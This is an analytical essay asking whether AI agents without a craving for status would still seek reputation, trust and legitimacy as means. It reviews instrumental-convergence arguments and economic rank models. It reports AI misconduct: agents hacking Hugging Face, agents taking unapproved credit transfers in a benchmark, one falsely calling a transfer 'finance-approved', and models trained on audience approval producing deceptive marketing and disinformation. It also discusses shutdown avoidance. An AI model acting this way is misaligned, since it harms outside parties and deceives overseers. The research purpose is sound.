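# Reputation, trust and legitimacy as means for AI agents that do not crave status

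## The status drive and the argument that AI would lack one

Status is rank in a social order as others recognise it. A status drive is the wish for rank or recognition for its own sake. Many historians and political scientists think this wish helps explain why individuals, and the governments they run, keep enlarging their aims. Several prominent scientists expect artificial intelligence to lack this drive, and therefore to be safer than ambitious humans in this respect, because natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for rank and no machine has gone through natural selection. Their critics reply that an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by taking actions in the world, could be wholly indifferent to admiration and still need people to believe it, rely on it and accept its decisions.

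### Recognition as a motive of people and states

In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) trace the idea that a desire for recognition enlarges ambition back to Thucydides and Hobbes. Thucydides named honour among Athens's motives for keeping its empire, and Hobbes counted glory among the three principal causes of quarrel.

Status is relative, which alone can keep a person or a government from ever having enough of it. Dafoe and colleagues point out that when one party's status rises, at least one other party's falls, even if only slightly. Someone who wants a comfortable house can finish building it, but someone who wants the grandest house in the street has to build again whenever a neighbour builds a grander one.

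Rising states also tend to gain recognition later than power. A country whose economy and army have outgrown its old place expects more say in world affairs, while the established powers still treat it as they did a generation earlier. According to one family of theories, war may follow if the declining leader will not or cannot revise the hierarchy to make room. Short of war, the rising state may pursue things it previously had no use for, such as a battle fleet or distant colonies, because other governments see them as marks of a great power.

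The statistical evidence is weaker than the theory. Early studies of the gap between states' actual and deserved rank gave inconsistent results. A newer study, cited by Dafoe and colleagues, suggests that states with less status than they deserve are more likely to intervene in ongoing conflicts than states with more. Researchers have mostly inferred a state's status from the diplomats other states send to its capital, a rough measure of esteem.

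In E-International Relations' *Why Nations Fight*, the theorist Richard Ned Lebow attributes the drive for status to people, since states have no feelings. He argues that everyone wants self-esteem, that people seek it through honour or rank, and that those who run a country or identify with it feel better about themselves when it wins.

Political scientists distinguish this motive from a concern for reputation, though everyday speech does not. Dafoe and colleagues define a reputation as a belief about an actor's traits or tendencies based on the actor's past behaviour, whereas status concerns position in a hierarchy of deference. A government that faces one separatist province today and could face ten more tomorrow has reason to refuse the first harshly, so that the others will expect the same treatment. It can reason this way without caring about its rank among nations. A government that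 insists on a seat at a conference of great powers, on matters in which it has nothing at stake, is seeking status.

Reputation and status also differ in who controls them. An actor can build a reputation by its own conduct, but the community confers status. Membership of the UN Security Council is a status that barely responds to short-term changes in what others think of the member. In other cases, reputation and status affect each other. A state known for backing down will find it hard to keep a high rank, and a high rank affects how others interpret a state's past.

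Dafoe and colleagues consider it largely futile to ask whether human leaders want these things for themselves or for what they bring, because the motives are so deeply intertwined. Even a leader's fury at an insult, which looks like pure feeling, may be strategically useful in a way that calm calculation could not be, because others will believe the threats of a leader prone to such fury. If an act of revenge proves ruinous, the disposition behind it may still have been worth having before the outcome was known. The motives could be easier to separate in an artificial agent, at least in theory, since its designers might leave out the feeling and keep the calculation.

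### Why optimists expect machines not to care

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. On this view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human despots got their goals from natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in our species. Pinker found it telling that so few forecasters imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. His later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats the argument and adds that natural selection is competitive, so reasoning in our species comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Engineers don't have to build those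 goals into AI.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2019), then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published their version of the argument on *Scientific American*'s blog network as *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination any more than horns do. In their view, people confuse intelligence with that drive because intelligence helped our ancestors, who were often violent primates, gain social dominance and so have offspring. They argue that because AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct, their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. They also cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while orangutans live mostly alone and the females show no interest in dominance.

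The animal cases support the claim that a clever creature need not seek dominance. They give less support to the further claim that a creature will seek dominance only if it has an instinct for it. Zador and LeCun also mention that male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. A planner with no instinct for dominance could work out that winning such fights is useful.

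LeCun has since put the argument explicitly in terms of status. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports on a conference in India in February 2026 where he said humans want to dominate because they are "social animals who crave prestige". He said machines would have this desire only if people hardwired it into them, and "of course, we won't do that".

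Events later that year cast some doubt on the argument. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the attack. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed leaky test environments, called such incidents entirely preventable, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". LeCun may well be right, but on that account, systems with no craving for prestige broke into another company's computers while carrying out an assigned task, so the lack of that craving did not protect anyone. Pinker's 2015 position has a related weakness. Pinker considered a machine that commandeers energy and disregards human safety to reach a goal, but answered that progress was slow enough to leave plenty of time for safeguards. The speed of progress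 since then does not undermine the point about motives, but it makes the reassurance about time look much worse.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a more radical version of this argument. He argues that writers on AI risk use the word "goal" for two very different things. An evolved creature carries a bundle of fixed drives from one situation to the next, along with a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it. A digital system has a narrow target that applies only in one context, and it does nothing without input. Boudry allows that AI systems could acquire real drives by replicating and competing in the wild over millions of rounds, so he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Without that process, in his view, a model that seems to scheme has no more stake in the outcome than one that professes love.

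### Final goals and instrumental goals

Pinker asked rhetorically why a superintelligent machine would want power. The standard answer depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goods, which it wants only because they help it reach a final goal. A train ticket, for example, is an instrumental good to a traveller who has no feelings about trains.

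Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built a general thesis on this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, could in principle go with almost any final goal. An AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate digits of pi. This opening part of the paper supports the optimists, including on recognition. An alien from a social species might resent free-riders or care about its reputation and appearance, because evolution tends to produce such motives. An artificial mind need not care intrinsically about any of these things, even slightly.

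Bostrom, unlike Pinker and LeCun, goes on to argue that some means are useful for so many ends that one can predict an agent's interest in them without knowing its ends. He calls this instrumental convergence. An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. The more intelligent an agent is, the likelier it is to recognise the reason to do so. Survival is the plainest example. A sand-counter that places no value on its own existence still has a reason to stay in operation, because it cannot count sand once it is switched off.

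Some earlier writing on the subject used the term "basic AI drives". Bostrom objects to the word "drives" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want to do, and nobody says that humans have a drive to file taxes. An agent could likewise look after its reputation because doing so helps it achieve its other goals, without craving status.

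Bostrom's list, however, does not include reputation. Its categories are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom does bring up trust in a discussion of exceptions. An agent may lose good deals if possible partners cannot trust it to keep its word, so Bostrom suggests that it might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal and let others verify that it has done so. The claim that being trusted is itself a convergent goal extends Bostrom's thesis, though this passage gives it some support.

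### Rank, and four things that are not rank

The extension needs exact words, because "respect" and "prestige" can mean almost anything in this area.

High status requires more than one person's deference. Others must also expect that deference and act on the expectation. Because rank is relative, not everyone can rank high.

Reputation is what others believe about an agent's future conduct because of its past conduct. An agent can have several reputations, such as one for paying its debts promptly and another for suing readily, and observers can disagree about it. Any number of agents can have a good reputation at once.

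Credibility is the degree to which others believe an agent's statements, promises or threats. A good record is one source of credibility, but a newcomer with no record can also make a promise credible by leaving a deposit.

Trust is the willingness to depend on an agent in a way that leaves one open to harm from it, which requires more than belief. A saver may believe every figure in a bank's accounts and still keep their money elsewhere. The saver trusts the bank only when they deposit the money there.

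Legitimacy is the belief, among those affected by an agent's role or decisions, that the agent is entitled to that role or to make those decisions. This belief can be wrong. For example, everyone may obey an official for years without knowing that the official's letter of appointment was forged. "Perceived legitimacy" is the safer term where people may be mistaken about an agent's entitlement.

"Standing" here means reputation, credibility, trust and legitimacy together, but not rank. Dafoe and colleagues, like many political scientists, use it to mean rank.

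A firm can have an excellent reputation and its customers' trust without having status. Suppose a firm makes the valves in every water main of a large region. It has delivered on time for thirty years, and the utilities order without checking because they do not expect a bad batch, even though one would flood streets. Hardly anyone outside the purchasing departments could name the firm, and nobody admires it or tries to impress others by working there, but it loses no orders as a result.

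An extortionist who has burned down two shops has a reputation, and also credibility, because the remaining shopkeepers believe the threats. They must also believe that a shop whose owner pays will not burn, or they would have no reason to pay, but none of them would trust the extortionist with the till. The extortionist has no legitimacy, because none of them thinks the money is owed, and they will stop paying once the police make it safe to stop. The extortionist may rank high among other criminals, but the shopkeepers would pay the same sum to someone with no standing whose threats they found equally convincing.

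A regulator who sets the price of water can have legitimacy without being much liked or, perhaps, much trusted. The companies think the price is too low, the customers think it is too high, and both may doubt the forecasts behind it. They comply anyway because the law gave the regulator the job and they accept that somebody has to decide. Unlike the extortionist, the regulator does not have to frighten each company again every year.

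An AI agent that did not value status for its own sake might still have a use for a firm's reputation if it needed customers, or for a regulator's legitimacy if it needed compliance. It might also have a use for an extortionist's reputation for carrying out threats, since standing does not always come from good behaviour.

### The counterargument in four premises

With these terms the reply to the optimists takes the following form.

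1. The agent has goals, but a wish for status for its own sake is not among them.
2. Standing helps with almost any goal.
3. A capable agent pursues what helps with its goals.
4. The pursuit of standing has no natural stopping point.

If all four are true, an agent without a status drive will still try to get more and more people to believe it, depend on it and accept its decisions. Its ambitions would grow much as a vain ruler's do, though for a different reason.

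Premise 1 comes from the optimists, and the counterargument assumes it for the sake of argument, but it can be disputed. Boudry doubts that AI systems have the kind of goals that could support ambitions. The counterargument works with a weaker definition, in which an agent has a goal if it chooses its actions by their effect on some outcome. The agent's work must also last long enough for other people's beliefs to affect the result.

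The opposite doubt is that language models might acquire a status drive from the enormous quantities of human writing they learn from. No model went through natural selection, but the people who wrote its training text are products of it, and their preoccupation with rank runs all through what they wrote. Bostrom thought that a digital mind made directly from a human template might inherit the template's motives and keep some of them even after people had enhanced it. A language model is not a copy of a brain, so the analogy is loose. Boudry holds that training produces only the appearance of human motives. The difference may not matter much to anyone who has to deal with the system, since an agent that imitates rivalry in its actions will have roughly the same effects as a rival. In any case, critics lose little by conceding that AI would lack a status drive, because an agent that had one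 would simply have one more reason to expand.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and Pinker unintentionally gives that premise some support. In the later essay, Pinker wrote that without the cooperation of humans, an AI with a will to power "would remain an impotent brain in a vat". Pinker meant this to be reassuring, but an agent in that position clearly has reason to seek whatever wins cooperation, and people cooperate more readily with a party whose word they believe and whose role they accept. How well this general reasoning holds in formal models of goal-directed agents is a separate question.

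Bostrom notes that better reasoning and better technology are sometimes not worth what an agent must give up to get them, and the same qualification applies to premise 3. A good reputation takes time to build, and keeping it may mean passing up gains. An agent whose task ends this afternoon, or one that can do the job alone, may have no use for a good reputation.

If premise 4 is false, the optimists are wrong in principle but can keep most of their practical reassurance. The agent would seek only as much belief and acceptance as its task required, just as the valve maker has no use for the trust of people who own no pipes. Bostrom argues that an agent could keep finding uses for more resources almost without limit. Standing is more limited than matter and energy, which can serve nearly any purpose, because it exists only in the minds of other parties and can get the agent only what they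 have to give.

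## Whether standing helps with almost any goal

Other parties can give an agent a great deal, including money, access, information and permission. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that standing is useful whatever the agent wants, even if no person has ever wanted it. Premise 3 is that a capable agent will therefore seek standing. Several philosophers have recently tried to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals. They wrote about power, survival and resources and hardly mentioned trust or reputation, but their methods apply to these too.

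### Predicting an agent whose goals nobody knows

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from a decision tree. At some forks the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance picks one with a known probability. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A plan for what to do at each of the agent's own forks determines the probability of every outcome, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. For example, a 70 per cent chance of a signed contract and a 30 per cent chance of none is a lottery. The agent values a position in the tree only for the lotteries it can still choose from there.

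The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how much it values that outcome. It then chooses the lottery with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Real systems may not choose this way, and Tarsney doubts a popular argument that highly optimised agents must do so. But the assumption doesn't restrict what the agent's goals are.

Tarsney represents ignorance about those goals by drawing the utilities at random under three conditions. First, the draw favours no outcome, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives a result exactly as likely as the original. Second, it can produce any pattern of preferences. Third, it almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally, because such an agent would have no goals. Power, in this framework, is the range of lotteries an agent can reach. It counts as a convergent goal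 if a random agent tends to choose the branch that offers more of it.

Tarsney proves that if one branch offers every lottery that the other offers and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to take the branch with more. The agent loses nothing by doing so, since its favourite lottery from the smaller set is still available, and for each added lottery some possible agents prefer it to everything in the smaller set. If the larger set lets an agent do a little better whatever its goal, the random agent is practically certain to take it. Tarsney thinks that, with a good deal of idealisation, money, energy and computing power come close to this.

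In practice, one set of options rarely contains another, because most choices rule out some outcomes while making others possible. Tarsney therefore also compares sets by size alone, ignoring which outcomes they contain. For example, a choice among three French cities is larger than a choice between two Japanese ones. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, and strictly more likely if the larger set is larger in every direction. It is never certain to do so, because some agents prefer the Japanese cities.

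### Trust as a longer list of options

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a practical way trust could give an agent more options. It proposes that less trusted agents have mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a strong reputation run with minimal intervention.

Suppose that, under rules like these, an untrusted agent can bring about outcome A or B, and a trusted one can also bring about C or D, which cost more than the cap allows. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, we can treat each of the four as equally likely to be its favourite. Half the time the favourite is C or D, and the agent does better with trust. Otherwise it is A or B, which the agent could have had anyway, so trust never makes the agent worse off in this example.

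That holds only if the agent gives up nothing to win trust. Suppose that utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that winning trust lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. Only about 38 per cent of random agents would then seek it. If winning trust lowered utility by 0.2, about 27 per cent would.

Trust can also close options. For example, clients might trust only agents whose work they can inspect, while an agent can do B only in private. An agent could then choose A or B without trust, and A, C or D with it. Half of all random agents would still prefer trust, a quarter would prefer to go without it because they want B most, and a quarter wouldn't care because they want A most. If trust closed off A as well, half would prefer trust and half would prefer to go without it.

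Trust may help an agent with goals that don't involve the people who trust it. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) points out that reputation affects how much a client will pay an agent for a job. The agent can then spend the money on purposes unrelated to the client.

An agent's power can consist largely of other people's willingness to go along with it. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's, which would be impossible with rank. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive once people want different things and stop deferring.

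### Why no single ranking works

Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal, whether power or anything else, can rank every pair of situations an agent might face. The proof uses two options that are hard to compare, which two kinds of standing can illustrate. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. Broad public acceptance would let it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The confidence of one powerful minister would let it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

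An agent that is content with anything except a single disaster should want public acceptance, which rules the disaster out, while the minister's backing would leave a one-in-six risk of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome should want the minister's backing, which gives it an even chance of that outcome, compared with one in three from public acceptance. A random agent's choice depends on whether the first kind of agent is more common than the second, and someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals doesn't know which is more common.

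Tarsney argues that convergence on power-seeking is a better guide to behavior when agents have a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than that for any agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents would be tempted, unless they could expect a very good result without seeking power or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Convergence may tell us rather little about behavior in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such control and seeking power usually means giving up "a quiet, carefree, private life".

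This is awkward for premise 2, because standing is most useful when many parties each control part of what an agent needs, and Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be least useful for predicting what agents do in those cases. An agent close to absolute power would gain little from anyone's good opinion.

### Having standing and going after it

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that certain things would be useful to have, and that it would be rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow isn't trying to make that much because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. People sometimes reply that pursuing such things would have few downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is simply something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something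 about the agent's desires.

Gallow then tests the second claim on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. In more complex decisions, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Of the means on Bostrom's list, the test supports only the preservation of one's own goals.

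Gallow did not consider trust or reputation. The bias towards later choices would support premise 2, since people offer more to an agent they trust. The bias against chance could support or weaken the premise. People respond more predictably to an agent they believe, but relying on their opinion makes the agent's plans depend on something it doesn't control.

Even the helpful bias can favour a dangerous gamble. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, a Sia that chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it is more likely to play, because more of the possible plans begin that way. By the same reasoning, such an agent might risk its reputation on a gamble that could lead to further choices.

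Tarsney and Gallow disagree more about what counts as an outcome than about the mathematics. The trust example treats A as the same outcome whether or not anyone trusts the agent. Gallow lets Sia care about how it arrives at a result, as real agents may. There are then six outcomes: A and B without trust, and A, B, C and D with it. If Sia's liking for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, its favourite is one of the four trusted outcomes two times in three. In the other third of cases, Sia would turn trust down even if it could have it without giving anything up. Premise 2 is therefore a tendency with many exceptions.

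Gallow adds that having many options can be a burden, because choosing takes effort and others may resent an agent with more options than they have. If they do, an agent that gathers power may lose their trust.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin examines what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but Sharadin argues that this has to mean more likely than under some particular alternative. For example, Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This gives us no reason to stay away from him, because he will probably never face that choice.

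Bostrom's claim about resources has the same gap. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with nearly any goal, but few agents will have only those two choices. An agent with reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be alarming, but many goals give no such reason. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin grants that having more resources might always help with open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi. But pursuing more may not help, because extreme wealth is harder to pursue than moderate wealth and the attempt can fail in worse ways.

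Premise 2 needs the same care. Some trust rather than none helps with most things that involve other people, though the valve maker has no use for more trust than its orders require. Sharadin notes that with a guaranteed basic income for every agent, no agent would have to choose between extreme resources and none. A guaranteed minimum of trust, such as a licence to do small jobs without a track record, might likewise spare new agents from having to win people over by whatever means they can.

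Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis in the same place as Gallow, into a claim about usefulness ("Goal Realization") and a claim about what agents will do ("Goal Pursuit"). Thorstad also describes a stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that many agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Premise 2 applies Goal Realization to standing, and premise 3 is the step from there to Goal Pursuit. Neither premise depends on the catastrophic claim.

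Even if standing helps with almost any goal, it is hard to infer that an agent will seek it, because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about self-preservation. Something that serves one goal may not serve the agent's goals as a whole, so predicting what the agent will do requires assumptions about its other goals and how much each one matters to it. For example, an agent that cares about candour as well as sales may pass up the trust it could win by flattery.

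Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Like Tarsney's results, it considers the ways an agent's values could be shuffled among outcomes, and it shows that most of them favour keeping options open. The theorem implies that most agents would avoid being shut down, because shutdown leaves only one state. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Counting states in the same way implies that most agents should enter Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being switched off, then counting states was already a poor guide in the shutdown case.

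This complaint applies to the trust example. An agent's favourite outcome had an even chance of being one that trust added only because the example listed four outcomes, two of them added by trust. Dividing C into ten variants raises the chance to 11 in 13, and dividing A into ten instead lowers it to 2 in 13, though nothing about the agent or its world has changed, so the original figure of one half was not a forecast. However the outcomes are divided, a more modest point still holds, that a trusted agent can do everything an untrusted one can if gaining trust requires no sacrifice and removes no options.

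Thorstad also objects that shuffled values are weak evidence about any actual agent. Someone who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her has that preference because of their upbringing, not just luck, and training similarly shapes the goals of an AI system. This may help premise 2, because companies train agents to do work for people, and goals of that kind depend on other parties far more often than random goals do. The case for standing can therefore rest on the jobs that agents actually have.

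*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow similarly on shutdown. Shutdown sets back any goal that takes time to reach, which follows from the goal itself and doesn't depend on how common different goals are. Likewise, a loss of trust sets back any goal that needs other people's continuing cooperation. This is nearly a truism, and it leaves open how hard an agent will work to avoid the loss. The paper makes the same concession to Gallow: "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

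### Where standing is useless or harmful

Reputations can conflict. A hospital's purchasing agent wants suppliers to expect it to walk away from a high price. An agent that settles patients' complaints wants patients to expect it to listen and, within reason, to give way. One agent doing both jobs under the same name can't easily have both reputations, since a supplier who hears how readily it compensates patients will hold out for more. Reputations for toughness and gentleness each open options that the other doesn't. A reputation for mercy would ruin the extortionist in the earlier example. So even if most agents have a use for some reputation, it doesn't follow that they would all seek the same one.

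Some goals are easier to achieve in obscurity. A developer who needs forty adjoining plots of land will pay far more for the last ten if the owners learn who is buying. A restaurant inspector whom every waiter recognizes will never see an ordinary dinner. A reputation for reliability also attracts customers, requests and scrutiny, which don't help an agent that wants to compute digits of pi undisturbed. Some kinds of standing are still useful in obscurity, though. The landowners must believe that the anonymous buyer will pay, and an escrow account can assure them of this without revealing the buyer's name.

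Short horizons weaken the case further. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk, and so would building goodwill with the shopkeeper. Sia still needs the shopkeeper to accept its money, but it can rely on the trust that a bank or card network has already built. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how agents with a valuable reputation must weigh the future gains from preserving it against what they could extract at once by behaving opportunistically. The fewer dealings an agent has ahead of it, the less it gains from preserving its reputation, and an agent with no future dealings gains nothing.

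Premise 2 therefore needs conditions. Standing helps an agent when its goals take time and depend on what other parties choose to do, and when being known doesn't defeat those goals. These conditions hold for much of the work that people want AI agents to do, such as buying, selling, negotiating and managing accounts, but not for many single errands. The kind of standing that helps also varies with the goal.

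### Whether present agents take useful means

Premise 3 is partly empirical. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it will do with tools and a deadline.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested agents' conduct directly with seven tasks that a remote office assistant might get, set in a simulated computer workspace. In one, the agent must keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall. In another, it must submit an analysis before its machine goes out of service. Every task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The agent learns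 about the rules and the shortcut from files and tools, and the prompt never suggests the shortcut.

Each task came in eight versions, so the researchers could compare one factor at a time: whether anyone was watching, how clear the rules were, how much was at stake, whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official route worked. Ten language models attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the workspace after each run to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, and the researchers added two cases by hand.

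Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference to the rate. Blocking the official route raised it from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points.

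The most informative comparison for premise 3 is between two versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. The rate at which agents took it was 7.6 points higher when it helped with the task than when it was pointless. Usefulness therefore seems to influence what these agents do, as the premise requires, though most of them left even a useful, permitted shortcut alone.

The agents were also fairly easy to steer. The researchers repeated the blocked-route version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced most of the cases, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way of reporting that the official route was blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an agent's interest in a useful means can depend heavily on whether it has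 an acceptable way to stop.

The benchmark records behaviour, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoid inferring goals from it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about InstrumentalEval, an earlier test with six subtasks based on the classic list of convergent goals. A high score on that test does not establish that a model has a corresponding internal goal or would behave the same way in other contexts.

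The results bear only indirectly on the pursuit of standing, because the benchmark measures instrumental behaviour in general and gives agents no reason to earn trust. The tasks are short and involve no live users or lasting institutions, so an agent's actions in one run do not affect how it is treated in the next. In one case, when the official route was blocked and 500 credits were still missing, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits. An agent protecting its reputation might act as GPT-5.5 did, but so would one that had learned to follow rules. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". This could be an attempt to stay credible or a careless report, and the researchers do not treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception.

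A direct test would need clients who remember how an agent treated them, and the agent would have to give something up to win their confidence. It would also need a control version in which their confidence does not help the agent reach its goals. If agents gave something up only when clients' confidence helped them reach their goals, that would be evidence that they seek standing as a means.

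## Competing for rank without valuing it

Many agents can have good reputations at once, but a client with one job to give may choose the agent with the highest rating. Reputation then works as rank, and an agent that wants the job has to outdo its rivals even if it doesn't care about being admired. In economic models from the early 1990s, the same mechanism leads people who want only ordinary goods to compete for rank much as people who crave it would.

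### Saving for a better match

In *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1991) try to explain why some countries save more and grow faster than others without assuming that tastes differ between countries. In their deliberately simplified model, every man in each generation marries one woman. Men inherit wealth, and each woman has some amount of a good that nobody can buy or store. Couples share what they have and care about their own consumption and their son's welfare, but they take no pleasure in being richer than their neighbours.

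Women with more of the special good attract more suitors, and a woman with several suitors takes the richest, because she will share his wealth. So the richest man marries the woman with the most of the good, the second richest marries the woman with the second most, and so on. A bequest therefore pays for a son's consumption, and its size compared with other bequests also decides whom he marries.

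A couple keeps adding to the bequest until the last unit saved is worth as much as the last unit consumed. In symbols,

u′(consumption now) = β × [A × u′(son's consumption) + m′(bequest)]

Here u′ is the value of a little more consumption, β is the weight the couple gives to the next generation, A is what a unit of savings yields a generation later, and m′ is how much better the son's match becomes if the bequest is slightly larger. Without m′ this is the textbook rule for saving. The families' concern for rank enters only through m′, which is zero whenever a larger bequest can't improve the match.

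In the simplest case, there are two generations and all fathers start with the same wealth. Their sons will marry women with different amounts of the good. Every family must still end up equally well off, because each could have saved as much as any other. The family whose son marries the woman with none of the good saves the normal amount. Every other family saves just enough extra that the sacrifice cancels the advantage of the better match.

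The families' wealth ranking never changes over many generations, although all but the poorest save more than they would if wealth didn't affect marriage. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1996), in *Class Systems and the Enforcement of Social Norms*, compare this extra saving to a prisoners' dilemma. Each family gains by saving more whatever the others do, but the parents would all be better off if none of them did. Their descendants might not be, because they inherit the extra savings.

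These families' concern for rank is induced, meaning that they care about rank only because it decides who gets a good match. Someone who saw only their financial accounts would probably conclude that they craved status. How much they care about rank depends on how valuable the match is. Cole and colleagues point out that if a good match mattered only slightly, families would save almost exactly what they would save if they were not competing for rank.

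### What people want and what they seem to want

*The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* (Postlewaite, 1997) distinguishes "deep" preferences from "reduced form" ones. Deep preferences are what people ultimately want, which in this model is consumption for themselves and their children. Reduced form preferences are the ones an economist has to attribute to people when the model omits part of their situation. For example, an economist who leaves marriage out of the model has to add a taste for rank to explain how much people save.

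Postlewaite compares treating a taste for rank as basic to saying that a diner likes hamburgers. A neurobiologist might object that the diner really likes a certain pattern of firing neurons, and that the hamburger is only a means to it. The objection doesn't matter for predicting what the diner will do if the price goes up, but it does for predicting how the diner will feel after eating hamburgers three times a day for a year, because by then the link between the food and the pleasure will have changed. Similarly, treating a taste for rank as basic does no harm while the link between rank and rewards stays fixed, but it becomes misleading once a new law or custom changes that link.

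Like Pinker and LeCun, Postlewaite grants that humans may have evolved a taste for rank, and explains how mate choice could have favoured it. If the traits that lead to high rank are heritable, females who choose high-ranking males tend to have high-ranking sons, so evolution favours females who notice rank and therefore males who strive for it. The taste could easily persist after the conditions that produced it have changed.

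Even so, Postlewaite prefers to leave a taste for rank out of economic models and derive the concern for rank from the situation. One reason is that an economist who can add any taste at will can explain any behaviour, and so predicts nothing. Another is that evolution is unlikely to have settled what people rank one another by. It might have made them sensitive to strength or speed, but probably not to university degrees. Deriving the concern also yields predictions that simply assuming a taste for rank does not. For example, if people buy expensive cars to show wealth that others can't otherwise see, they should spend more on cars in large communities than in small ones where everybody knows who is rich. Postlewaite offers this as an illustration and had not tested it.

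Parents who care only about how much their children will consume might still raise them to want to be richer than others, because the children might otherwise overlook the connection between rank and consumption, or see it and choose leisure anyway. This is an in-between case, since the children have a real taste for rank but their parents instilled it only to increase their consumption.

This bears on LeCun's assurance that engineers would never hardwire a craving for prestige into machines. A developer whose agents earn money by topping rankings would be in roughly the parents' position. Training might have a similar effect without anyone intending it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences of buyers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. Vote share rose by 4.9 per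 cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. The misconduct appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. These figures describe what the models wrote, so they don't establish whether the models came to want approval in any sense. But they show that competition for approval can shape a system's conduct without any evolved appetite for it.

### When rank is inherited

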